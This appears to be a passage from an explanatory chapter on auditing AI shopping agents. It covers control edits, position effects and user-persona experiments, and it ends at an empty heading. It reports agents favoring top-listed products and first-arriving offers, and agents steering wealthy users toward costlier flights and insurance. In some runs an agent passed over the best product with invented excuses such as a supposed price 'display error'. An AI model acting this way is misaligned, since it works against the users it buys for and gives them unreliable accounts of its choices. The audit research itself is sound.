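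Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The price is $5" can mean that the price happens to be $5, as in ordinary sales records, where the prices of competing products tend to move together. It can also mean that an experimenter has set the price to $5 and changed nothing else. In the notation of causal inference, the first reading is P(purchase | price) and the second is P(purchase | do(price)). A model that has learned mainly from ordinary records may well respond to the first reading when the researcher intended the second.

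Gui and Toubia studied models that imitate shoppers, but an agent that shops for someone can also infer other things from the attribute being changed. Whether this is a problem for an audit depends on the auditor's question. A seller who wants to know if a higher price will lose sales needs to measure the whole effect, including anything the agent infers from the price. An auditor who claims that an agent favors a brand for no good reason has to show that such inferences don't explain the preference.

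### Stating the details outright

An auditor can keep the model from guessing a detail by stating it in the prompt. The field descriptions in the email experiment did this and removed most of the aversion to `recipient_id`. *A Cue's Hidden Price* varied the price of one product while showing the competing product beside it at a fixed price, so the model didn't have to guess what the competitor cost. The researchers acknowledge that a model may still treat a higher price as a sign of quality.

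The drawback is that a model may give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and refused it whenever it cost more. Real shoppers compare prices less closely and have other reasons for choosing a drink. Gui and Toubia also increased the number of characteristics used to describe each customer from 14 to 30. The model's predictions of people's choices improved at first, then got worse as the descriptions grew longer.

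Gui and Toubia therefore recommend telling the model about the experiment. They told it that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and asked it to predict what a customer unaware of this would do. This reduced the prediction error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. The method is sensible for simulating customers but poorly suited to auditing agents, because an auditor wants to know how an agent responds to an ordinary product page. A notice that the prices are random would make the page unlike any the agent will see in use.

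### Control edits

Auditors can also compare the original edit with control edits, which change the text in a similar way but should not affect the choice. In the email experiment, `receiver` was a control for `recipient_id`. Both names replaced `to`, but only `recipient_id` suggested a different kind of input. The models avoided `recipient_id` much more than `receiver`, so renaming the field could not by itself explain the avoidance.

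Bellibatlu and colleagues included three controls in their clinical test:

- **An identical prompt.** The agent receives the same text again, which shows how often its decisions change when nothing else does.
- **A sham attribute.** The description mentions a real but clinically irrelevant detail, the patient's eye color.
- **A rare word.** The description gives the patient an invented nationality, with the same number of words as the real descriptions. Some names for real groups are rarer than others in text, and a model might react to the rarity instead of the group.

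Under their rule, a difference between patients is credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest effect among the three controls. In the pilot, each comparison covered 24 decisions. The most influential description of a patient changed six of them, while the identical prompt changed five, the eye color two and the invented nationality one. The excess is therefore one decision, whereas without the controls all six changes might have been taken as a finding about patients. These counts illustrate the method but are not reliable evidence about the agent, because the faulty reference prompt affected all of them. The rule is also strict in small samples, since the largest of the three control counts may be high by chance and hide a real effect.

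When an edit adds a sentence, the control can be a neutral sentence of similar length. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested a neutral sentence by adding "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" to one product in each pair of equally priced headphones. GPT-4o chose the headphones with this sentence in 99 percent of trials, while the seven other models tested chose them in 42 to 55 percent. GPT-4o also chose headphones with a best-seller claim every time, so comparing them with headphones that had no added sentence could not show whether the claim itself mattered.

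The researchers gave the competing headphones a neutral sentence of the same length as the best-seller claim. They then raised the price of the headphones with the claim until GPT-4o chose them only half the time. The price premium at that point was 12.9 percent when the competitor had no added sentence and 10.6 percent when it had the neutral one. When both products had neutral sentences, the premium was only 0.9 percent. Most of the claim's effect therefore came from its meaning rather than from the added text.

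A sentence meant to be neutral may not be neutral for every model. The researchers repeated the test with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The control sentence mentioned a printed identification code, and Jev chose the headphones with that sentence in only 32 percent of trials when the competitor had a different neutral sentence. As a result, the best-seller claim appeared to be worth a price premium of 16.6 percent against the control sentence, but only 2.0 percent against no sentence. An auditor who used the control sentence without testing it on Jev would have overstated the claim's effect about eightfold.

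Larger edits need controls for length too. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) studies systems that retrieve documents before answering a question. Adding supporting passages made the input about 57 tokens longer on average, and deleting unhelpful ones made it about 451 tokens shorter. The researchers compared these edits with versions that contained unrelated passages instead, keeping the average difference in length below 0.2 tokens.

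In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), researchers replaced a model's earlier replies in a conversation with a short neutral text. They also ran a version that repeated the neutral text until it was as long as the original reply, to separate the loss of content from the loss of length. This keeps the length constant but introduces repetition, which may have its own effect.

### Changing a string and changing the thing it describes

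Even a well-controlled paired prompt has the same limit as the résumé experiments, which tested responses to names and not to race. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that swapping a string is a narrower test than counterfactual fairness, a concept from the study of algorithmic bias. Its definition uses a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others. Changing one variable in the model also changes everything that depends on it. If another company had made a lamp, for example, its materials, price and reviews might all have been different. Replacing the brand name on the product page leaves these details unchanged, and may describe a lamp that no company would make.

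The narrower test is sometimes the right one. A developer deciding whether to rename an input needs to know the effect of the name alone, because nothing else about the tool will change. A regulator asking whether agents put small manufacturers at a disadvantage needs a broader test. Small manufacturers may have fewer reviews as well as less familiar names, and swapping names between otherwise identical listings won't measure the effect of the reviews. An agent may also ignore an explicit label but respond to other signs of the same attribute. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the example of medical records, where a name or ZIP code can indicate a patient's background.

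Results can also depend on the string chosen to express an attribute. An auditor who tested alternative field names with `recipient_id` alone would conclude that models strongly avoid them, while one who used only `receiver` would find little effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports that the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" added a premium of only 1.9 percent to a coffee machine, compared with 21.6 percent when "coffee experts" replaced "audio experts". Testing several wordings of the same attribute helps an auditor tell whether an agent is responding to the attribute or to one particular phrase.

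## Changing the order of the options

Every list puts some option first, so an auditor who compares brands or wordings must also account for position. When two tools differed only in name, for example, five models chose the first one listed in 92 to 100 percent of trials. A position effect is the change in an option's share of choices caused only by its place in the list. Auditors measure it by showing an agent the same options in several orders and counting how often it chooses each option in each place.

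### How many orders an audit needs

The most thorough design, full permutation, uses every possible order. Five options have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, with each option first in 24 of them, so the design takes at least 120 runs. The number of orders grows quickly as the list gets longer, and eight options, as on an ACES page, have 40,320.

Cyclic rotation needs only five runs for five options. The auditor starts with one order, such as ABCDE, and moves the first option to the end before each new run, which gives BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Every option then appears in every position equally often, which is called counterbalancing. *BiasBusters* rotates its lists of interchangeable tools this way. But the options keep their neighbors, and B comes directly after A in four of the five orders. If A is such a bargain that whatever follows it looks expensive, B will lose sales in most runs,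 and the auditor may mistake this for a bias against B. Ten well-chosen orders can fix this by placing each option directly after every other option twice.

Random shuffling draws a new order for each run. It allows any number of runs but balances the positions only on average. With five options, each option has about a one-in-three chance of never coming first in five runs. In 100 runs, it comes first about 20 times, give or take 4, which is close enough for most purposes. Shuffling also works with long lists and is easy to combine with random changes to other details.

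An agent may answer differently when it sees the same order twice, so one run per order is rarely enough. With five options, twenty runs per order would take 100 runs with cyclic rotation and 2,400 with full permutation.

### An even split can hide a position effect

Counterbalancing keeps position from favoring one brand in the totals, but it can also hide how much position matters. Suppose an auditor has each of three agents choose between brands A and B 100 times, listing A first in half the runs.

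| Agent | Brand A's share (%) | First-listed brand's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 50 | 100 |
| Flips a fair coin | about 50 | about 50 |
| Always buys brand A | 100 | 50 |

An auditor who reports only the brand shares would describe the first two agents as equally neutral. But in a store that always lists A first, the agent that takes the first option buys A every time, while the coin flipper still buys it half the time. To distinguish them, the auditor also has to report how often each agent chooses each position.

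Another common measure is how often a decision changes when the options are reordered. LechMazur (2026) had language models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then again in the opposite order. The median model changed its verdict in 45 percent of the pairs that the benchmark counts as decisive, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66 percent. These models were judging stories, not buying things for a user, but the rate can be calculated the same way for purchases.

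If order has no effect and a judge picks one particular version with probability *p* each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 percent. Indecision alone could therefore explain the median contradiction rate of 45 percent, but not GPT-5.4's rate of 66 percent. The models also picked the version shown first 63 percent of the time on average, which is more direct evidence of a position effect because indecision alone would give 50 percent.

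The effect of position is easier to isolate when no option is better than another. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had several models compare résumés, and also choose among colors to remove other influences. Products in a store differ in many ways, so an audit of a shopping agent has to separate the effect of position from those of price, ratings and everything else on the page.

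### The ACES shopping experiments

Allouah and colleagues did this with eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category they generated 500 versions of a page that showed the same eight products in two rows of four. Every version put the products in a new random order and also changed their details:

- It multiplied each price by a random factor, which fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time.
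- It moved each rating up or down by at most 80 percent of its distance from five stars, so a rating of 4.5 could become anything from 4.1 to 4.9.
- It multiplied each review count by a factor that fell between 0.37 and 2.7 about two thirds of the time.
- It gave one to four products a "Sponsored" tag, one of the others an "Overall Pick" tag, and another a notice that only a few were left.

This design changes nearly all the attributes at once, whereas a paired prompt changes one at a time. Because the changes are random, every run provides evidence about every attribute, but the auditor needs a statistical model to separate their effects.

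For this, the researchers used a conditional logit, which gives each option a score and turns the scores into choice probabilities. The score of product *j* on a given page is

Uⱼ = β_row + β_column + β_tags + β_price ln(priceⱼ) + β_reviews ln(reviewsⱼ) + β_rating ratingⱼ + θⱼ

Each β is a coefficient that the researchers estimate from the agent's choices. The term θⱼ covers whatever stays the same about the product in every version, such as its brand, title and picture. The probability that the agent buys product *j* is then

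P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. The formula has the same form as the one that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. Here, though, the scores are the auditor's summary of the agent's behavior, and they don't describe any calculation inside the model.

The coefficients for GPT-4.1 show how this works. The top row adds 1.045 to a product's score compared with the bottom row. Compared with the fourth column, the first column adds 1.122, the second adds 0.019 and the third subtracts 0.013. If all eight products were identical and had no tags, every other term would be the same for each of them and would cancel out. The top-left product would have a score of 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and exp(2.167) is about 8.73. The bottom-right product would have a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1. Over all eight places the exponentials add up to about 23.36,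 so

P(top left) = 8.73 / 23.36 ≈ 37 percent

P(bottom right) = 1 / 23.36 ≈ 4 percent

If position did not matter, each would get 12.5 percent. The same calculation for every place and model gives the following shares, in percent.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5 | 37.4 | 13.1 |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
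| Top row, column 3 | 23.4 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 9.3 |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 14.3 |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 12.1 |

All three models favor the top row, but they prefer different columns. GPT-4.1 favors the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the second and third, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A product in the top-left corner would do very well with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4. Position also has a large effect compared with other details, since a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

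These shares depend on the form of the statistical model as well as on the data. The formula adds a row effect to a column effect, so it cannot represent a preference for one corner alone. If GPT-4.1 favors the top-left corner but not the rest of the first column, the formula will wrongly attribute some of that preference to the bottom-left corner. The 13.1 percent share estimated for the bottom-left corner may therefore be too high. An auditor could check this by estimating a separate coefficient for each of the eight places.

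A conditional logit also assumes that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on the other options on the page. Real choices can violate this assumption. If a store lists a second copy of the same watch, the copy will probably take most of its sales from the original, but under the formula it would take the same proportion of sales from every watch. Gemini 3.5 Flash violated the assumption more clearly with the email tools, where its preference between long and short descriptions depended on how many tools had each.

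### Telling the agent to ignore position

To counter the effect of position, Allouah and colleagues told the agent to ignore where a product appeared and judge only its title, price, ratings, reviews and perhaps tags. In another version, they also added "The user is price sensitive."

The table shows the percentage of purchases that would come from the top row if all eight products were identical, based on the published row coefficients. A value of 50 would mean no preference between the rows.

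| Model | Usual prompt, August 2025 | Usual prompt, September 2025 | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77 | 78 | 74 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 75 | 73 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 66 | 60 | 45 |

The instruction to ignore position reduced the top row's share by only two to six points from its September level. The researchers report no statistically significant change in position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. But Claude's published row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, which suggests a real change, because the drop is about three times the expected chance error if the two sets of runs were independent. Most of the preference still remained.

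The sentence about price had a larger effect. It made the models respond much more strongly to price and weakened their preference for the top row. GPT-4.1's price coefficient, for example, went from −1.6 to −9.2. On a page where prices differ, position would then decide far fewer purchases. Telling the agent what the user wants seems to reduce position bias more than telling it what to disregard, but it doesn't eliminate the bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up slightly preferring the bottom row.

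### When the page becomes a list

The top-row preference could come from how a model reads a screenshot. To test this, the researchers replaced the page with a plain data list without images. Each entry gave a product's number, title, price, rating and review count, with fields such as `sponsored` and `overall_pick` marked true or false.

Position still affected the models' choices. With eight identical products, the published coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the first one 30 percent of the time and the last one 4 percent. GPT-4.1 would buy the first 27 percent of the time and the last 9 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third product and was about twice as likely to choose it as an identical one in last place. The Gemini estimate is based on 100 runs per category instead of 500.

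The pattern changed somewhat in the list, however. Claude Sonnet 4 favored the second and third columns on the page but the first entry in the list, and GPT-4.1 favored its preferred position less strongly in the list. The tags also had much more influence there. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selection from 10 to 24 percent on the page and from 10 to 58 percent in the list. This may be because a small badge in a picture is easier to overlook than a field set to true.

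The two versions also differed in their answer format. On the page, the prompt asked the agent to explain its reasoning before it bought anything. In the list version, the answer had to begin with the number of the chosen product, so the models committed to a product before writing any comparison. The experiment shows that position effects don't require a picture, but it cannot show how much of the change in their shape came from removing the picture rather than from the new answer format.

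### Tests with one right answer

Position can influence a choice most when the products are similar. To test whether agents notice when one product is plainly better, Allouah and colleagues made all eight products identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a rating 0.1 higher. An agent fails if it buys any of the other seven, so an agent choosing at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time. The table gives the failure rates in percent.

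| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed the rating test 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

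The researchers found three kinds of explanation accompanying the failures. In some, the agent treated the products as identical, mostly when the difference was very small. In others, it identified the best product but bought another without giving a reason. In the rest, it gave a reason for passing over the best product, for example that the lower price was probably a display error or that it preferred the "standard" price. An auditor could better test whether position was responsible by counting how often the wrongly chosen products appeared in each position on the page.

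Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes in these tests, but it still favored the top row when the products differed in several ways. A perfect score on questions with one right answer therefore does not rule out a position effect in the open-ended choices that users delegate.

### Preferences that change with the model

Position effects can also change when a developer updates a model. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with its replacement, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the products had been identical, the preview version would have made 48 percent of its purchases from the top row, a slight but statistically detectable preference for the bottom row. The new version would have made 64 percent from the top.

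The update also shifted sales in categories other than lamps. The Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watch purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points, and the most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. Prices and titles had not changed, so a seller who had tuned a listing to the preview version would have seen demand shift with nothing on the page to explain it.

The coefficients above describe models from 2025. In a newer version of their study, Allouah and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that position effects differed across models, so a store's ranking does not give the same advantage with every agent. The newer models still penalized sponsored products and rewarded those the platform endorsed.

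### Position before the choice

ACES shows the agent all eight products at once, so position can affect only the final choice. In a real store, an agent may open only some of the product pages, and it is unlikely to buy a product whose page it never opens.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied this earlier step in 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, but the effect was smaller for the agents. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. This pattern is consistent with the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

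An auditor who shuffles a long list and records only purchases can't tell why a product in the middle sells poorly. The agent may never have opened its page, or it may have opened the page and preferred another product. The auditor can distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies, by also recording which pages the agent visits.

### The first offer to arrive

Options can also reach an agent one after another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents buy for customers from other agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives order proposals, and accepts one by paying. Its instructions are to find a business that meets all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

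The researchers tested for position effects using three identical businesses. The order of the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose the three businesses at nearly equal rates. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the business listed third 57.1 percent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 percent for contractors, compared with the 33.3 percent expected if order had no effect.

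The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model favored the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the model accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. The large ratios are imprecise because the third proposal's share was often close to zero, so one or two more acceptances would change them greatly.

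Each test may have included only a handful of purchases, since 13.3 percent is two in fifteen and 57.1 percent is four in seven. The preference for the first proposal is still strong and consistent enough across models to be convincing. The near-equal rates for search order are weaker evidence, since a test of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. They don't contradict the position effects in ACES, which rest on nearly 4,000 choices per model.

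Accepting the first offer also differs from taking the top item on a page, where the agent can see the alternatives. An agent with one proposal doesn't know whether a better one is coming. If the offer is good and waiting has a downside, accepting it may be sensible. In the test with identical businesses, the customer lost nothing when the agent accepted the first offer.

In a separate experiment, the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. They measured consumer welfare, which is the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus the prices paid. Welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hypothesize that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early, and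 accept them. A longer list could also lower welfare by making it harder for the agent to decide whom to contact. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the list.

An auditor could test the hypothesis by counterbalancing time as well as position, delaying replies so that each business answers first equally often. If welfare recovered whenever the best business answered first, early acceptance would be the likely cause. A marketplace could also hold all proposals until a deadline and present them together, but the agent would then be choosing from a list, which introduces position effects.

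### One order in actual use

An auditor can average results over many orders, but a user's agent sees only one, which the platform chooses. In a balanced experiment with eight identical products, each product gets 12.5 percent of GPT-4.1's purchases. If a store always puts its own brand in the top-left corner, that brand gets 37 percent. So although the balanced figure fairly measures the agent's preference between brands, it doesn't reliably predict what the agent will buy in that store.

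Platforms can sell this advantage. With position held constant, a "Sponsored" tag made all three models in the original ACES study less likely to buy a product, but an advertiser usually gets a better position along with the tag. According to the published coefficients, an ad that moves a product from the bottom row to the top roughly triples its odds of being bought by Claude Sonnet 4 and roughly doubles them for GPT-4.1, even after the penalty for the tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects nearly cancel out.

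A preference for the top of the page can be reasonable. Stores often rank products by sales or by how well they match a search, so an agent with no other information could treat a high rank as a sign of quality. In ACES the order was random and unrelated to quality, but the usual prompt didn't include that fact. This explanation fits the preference for the top row better than the column preferences, since the three models favored different columns. It also doesn't explain why the preference persisted despite an explicit instruction to ignore position.

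An agent's developer could shuffle the listings before the model reads them, so that no seller could profit from a fixed position. Shuffling would discard any useful information in the store's ranking. It would also leave the model's preference for certain positions intact, so a user would still sometimes get a worse lamp because of where it landed in the list. To reduce that risk, the agent would have to consider the same lamps in several orders and buy the one it chose most often, which multiplies the computation needed for every purchase.

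## Changing the persona of the user

An agent can give two people different answers to the same request, with the same products in the same order, because it has different information about each person. This information makes up the user's persona. An auditor measures its effect by changing the persona while keeping the request and the choice set the same.

Agents learn about their users in three ways. A stated persona is a line in the prompt, such as "I'm a graduate student on a tight budget", which the model reads every time. A retrieved persona is a profile the agent can look up with a tool, so it has no effect unless the agent looks. An inferred persona comes from material written for another purpose, such as the emails in the user's inbox, or from the way the user writes.

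*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared stated and inferred personas by sending chatbots of that year 120,000 invented requests to recommend universities or neighborhoods. Some requests included a statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black", while others only used a dialect or mentioned things that the models associate with a racial group. Stating a race had the largest effect. For example, the chatbots recommended neighborhoods with more Black residents to users who said they were Black. Mentioning associated things had a smaller but consistent effect, and using a dialect had a minimal effect that was only sometimes detectable.

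### Testing several facts at once

Personal traits are often correlated. Executives, for example, usually have more money than hourly workers and live in more expensive neighborhoods, so if an agent recommends costlier insurance to real executives, an auditor can't easily tell whether their job, wealth or neighborhood is responsible. In a factorial design, the auditor avoids this problem by inventing a user for every combination of these traits.

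Suppose an auditor varies two facts, finances and health, and records the average monthly price of the insurance plans that an agent recommends.

| | Struggling financially | Wealthy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $250 | $350 | $100 |
| Chronically ill | $400 | $600 | $200 |
| Difference | $150 | $250 | |

Wealth raises the price by $100 for healthy users and $200 for ill ones, an average of $150. Illness raises it by $200 on average. The design is efficient because all four users contribute to both estimates. It also shows that wealth has a larger effect when the user is ill, which an auditor would have missed by starting with the healthy, struggling user and changing one fact at a time.

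The number of users doubles with each added fact, and some of them are unusual people, such as a millionaire with an hourly job.

### Wealth and price in *Et Tu, Brute?*

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used this design to test whether agents recommend more expensive options to wealthier people. Their 32 users, all named Alex, cover every combination of five attributes with two levels each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Each of the 16 wealthy users has a counterpart who is short of money but otherwise identical.

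The agents looked for flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance in Colorado, and doctoral programs in computer science. Each domain had a fixed catalog of 200 options, which the agent searched before recommending five. Flights cost from $91 to $883, and insurance plans from $85 to $1,350 a month. These prices were the same for every user, so one user could see higher prices than another only if the agent recommended different options to each.

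Each user made four kinds of request: an open one ("Find me a flight"), one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality, and one with a limit, such as a flight under $200. The researchers paired each of these with five remarks that gave no hint of wealth, such as "I need to make a decision soon", which made 20 requests per user. With 32 users, three domains, 13 models and 13 ways of giving the agent personal information, this comes to 324,480 runs. In a smaller set of runs, the agent had no information about the user.

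The main outcome was the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy users minus the average for struggling users. When agents could look up the full profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with usable data, after a correction for the number of tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect relative to the spread of its prices, with gaps of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. The gaps for GPT-5.5 were $92 and $122.

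The table shows the flight gap in dollars for six of the models, averaged over the four kinds of request.

| Model | Profile in prompt | Profile looked up | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 136 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 248 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 249 | 177 | 17 | 197 | 175 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 154 | 138 | −5 | 153 | −2 | 17 |
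| GPT-5 | 153 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 134 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64 | 13 | −2 | 25 | 13 | 5 |

A persona's effect depends on how the agent receives it as well as on its content. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more strongly to a profile in its prompt than to one it looked up, while Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 percent of runs but had a gap of only $13. Priyanshu and colleagues cite this as evidence that an agent can find such information without acting on it. But the model's gap was $64 when the same profile was in the prompt, so how strongly it responds to the information seems to depend on how it receives it.

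These results come from single exchanges between the agent and invented people with extreme finances. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that the paper has not been peer reviewed and that OpenAI says the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

### Comparing with an agent that knows nothing about the user

The $198 gap could arise because the agent offers wealthy users more expensive flights than usual, struggling users cheaper ones, or both. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used the runs without personal information as a baseline. On average, the profile raised flight prices by $85 for wealthy users and lowered them by $51 for struggling users. For insurance, it raised monthly prices by $172 for wealthy users and lowered them by $14 for struggling users, though the reduction could be due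 to chance.

The imbalance was greatest when users stated no price preference. In those cases, flight and insurance recommendations rose 35.9 percentile points in the catalog's price ranking for wealthy users but fell only 2.4 points for struggling users. The researchers conclude that personalization in these two domains consists mostly of steering wealthier people toward expensive options.

A simpler explanation for part of this imbalance could be that the agent already recommends inexpensive flights when it knows nothing about the user, which leaves little room to go lower. If its baseline recommendation is at the 10th percentile of the price ranking, it can move up by 90 percentile points but down by only 10. Reporting the baseline percentile beside each change would show how much room there was.

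An agent that is given no user persona may still assume a typical user, so its answers are not necessarily neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots gave users who did not mention race much the same recommendations as users who said they were White. People of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that fit them. If an auditor treats the no-persona answers as neutral, White users will appear to receive no special treatment, even though the default already suits them.

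### Finding wealth in an inbox

In another part of the experiment, the agent had no profile but could read ten emails, two about each attribute. The subject lines were the same for wealthy and struggling users, and only the body differed. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for wealthy users and $31,400 in wages for struggling ones. The agent could therefore easily infer the user's wealth once it opened the right email.

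When agents could see only the subject lines, no model had a statistically significant gap. With the whole inbox available, the average flight gap was about a third of the gap with a full profile. But several models had a larger gap when they could open only two emails than when they could open all ten. Claude Opus 4.8's gap fell from $248 with two emails to $59 with all ten, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from $175 to $91. Gemini opened both financial emails first in 97 percent of runs with the two-email limit. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that reading more emails dilutes the evidence of wealth.

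The experiment's design may exaggerate this dilution. Each attribute varies independently, so a wealthy user's inbox often contains signs of poverty, such as a message about preventing eviction. Only one of the 16 wealthy users has the favorable version of all five attributes. In a real wealthy person's inbox, most messages would probably be consistent with wealth, and reading more of them could strengthen the agent's inference.

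The pattern was also less regular for insurance, where Claude's gap was $134 a month after two emails, $266 after four, and $115 with the whole inbox.

### Blocking part of the profile

A privacy setting might let users hide some facts from their agents. To test such a setting, the researchers had the profile tool refuse requests for one attribute at a time. Blocking finances nearly closed the flight gap, leaving it between −$11 and $17 across the 13 models.

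This is weaker support for such a setting than it seems. Every wealthy user has a counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighborhood. Once the tool hides their finances, the agent receives the same information about both, so their average prices should match apart from chance. The prices would match even if the agent recommended much more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers.

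Because executives are usually richer among real users, an agent that relied on job titles instead of bank balances would still steer many wealthy people toward expensive flights. An auditor could check for this reliance by hiding users' finances and comparing the agent's choices for executives and hourly workers. Another test would use invented users whose attributes occur together as often as they do in the population.

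Hiding the user's job widened the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models. On insurance, GPT-5.5's gap rose by 40 percent, from $122 to $171 a month. The design made job and wealth unrelated, so the job could not have served as a proxy for wealth. More likely, the job sometimes contradicted the financial information. An agent may hesitate to recommend an expensive plan to a wealthy user who works hourly shifts, and hiding the job removes that reason to hesitate.

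### Brand recommendations for different buyers

Personas can also affect which companies an agent mentions. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) let models search for information and asked them questions such as which customer-management software is best. The researchers work at a company called Unusual, and their paper includes marketing advice for brands.

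The researchers wrote ten personas, including an American founder working alone without outside investors, a purchasing executive at a large American company, and a finance manager in Germany. Each question began with a line stating the persona. For each persona, GPT-5.4 mini answered eight questions ten times on a low reasoning setting and ten times on a high one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered four of those questions ten times per persona on a low setting, bringing the total to 2,000 runs. Two other models read every answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both agreed it was.

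The researchers compared sets of brands using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one founder hears about brands A, B, C and D and another about A, B and E, the sets share two of five brands and the similarity is 0.4. Answers vary even when the persona stays the same, so the comparison between personas means little on its own. The study therefore also split each persona's ten runs in half and compared the halves.

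| Model and reasoning setting | Same persona | Different personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 0.467 | 0.346 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 0.505 | 0.343 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.424 | 0.222 | −0.20 |

Changing the persona reduced the overlap in every case, and the researchers estimate that the reductions were larger than chance would explain. The size of the reduction is less certain because the same-persona figures compare sets built from five runs each, while the different-persona figures compare sets built from ten, and adding runs can itself change the overlap. Using sets of five runs for both comparisons would remove this problem.

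Recommendations of mid-sized brands changed most between personas: 39 to 75 percent of them changed, compared with about 20 to 29 percent for category leaders. For established challengers, the tier just below the leaders, the figure was 5 to 13 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and 23 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages overstate the persona's effect because they include changes that would have occurred even if the persona had stayed the same. The difference between mid-sized and better-known brands could also partly reflect how consistently a model names famous brands from one run to the next.

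Each persona combined an industry, a company size, a role and a country, so the audit can't show which of these mattered. Some differences are easy to explain, such as the accounting product lexoffice appearing for the German manager. Jack and colleagues point out that a model recommending the same software to a lone founder and a large company might be failing to use relevant information. They had no independent record of which brands suited each buyer, so they could not tell good tailoring from stereotyping.

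### When a different answer is justified

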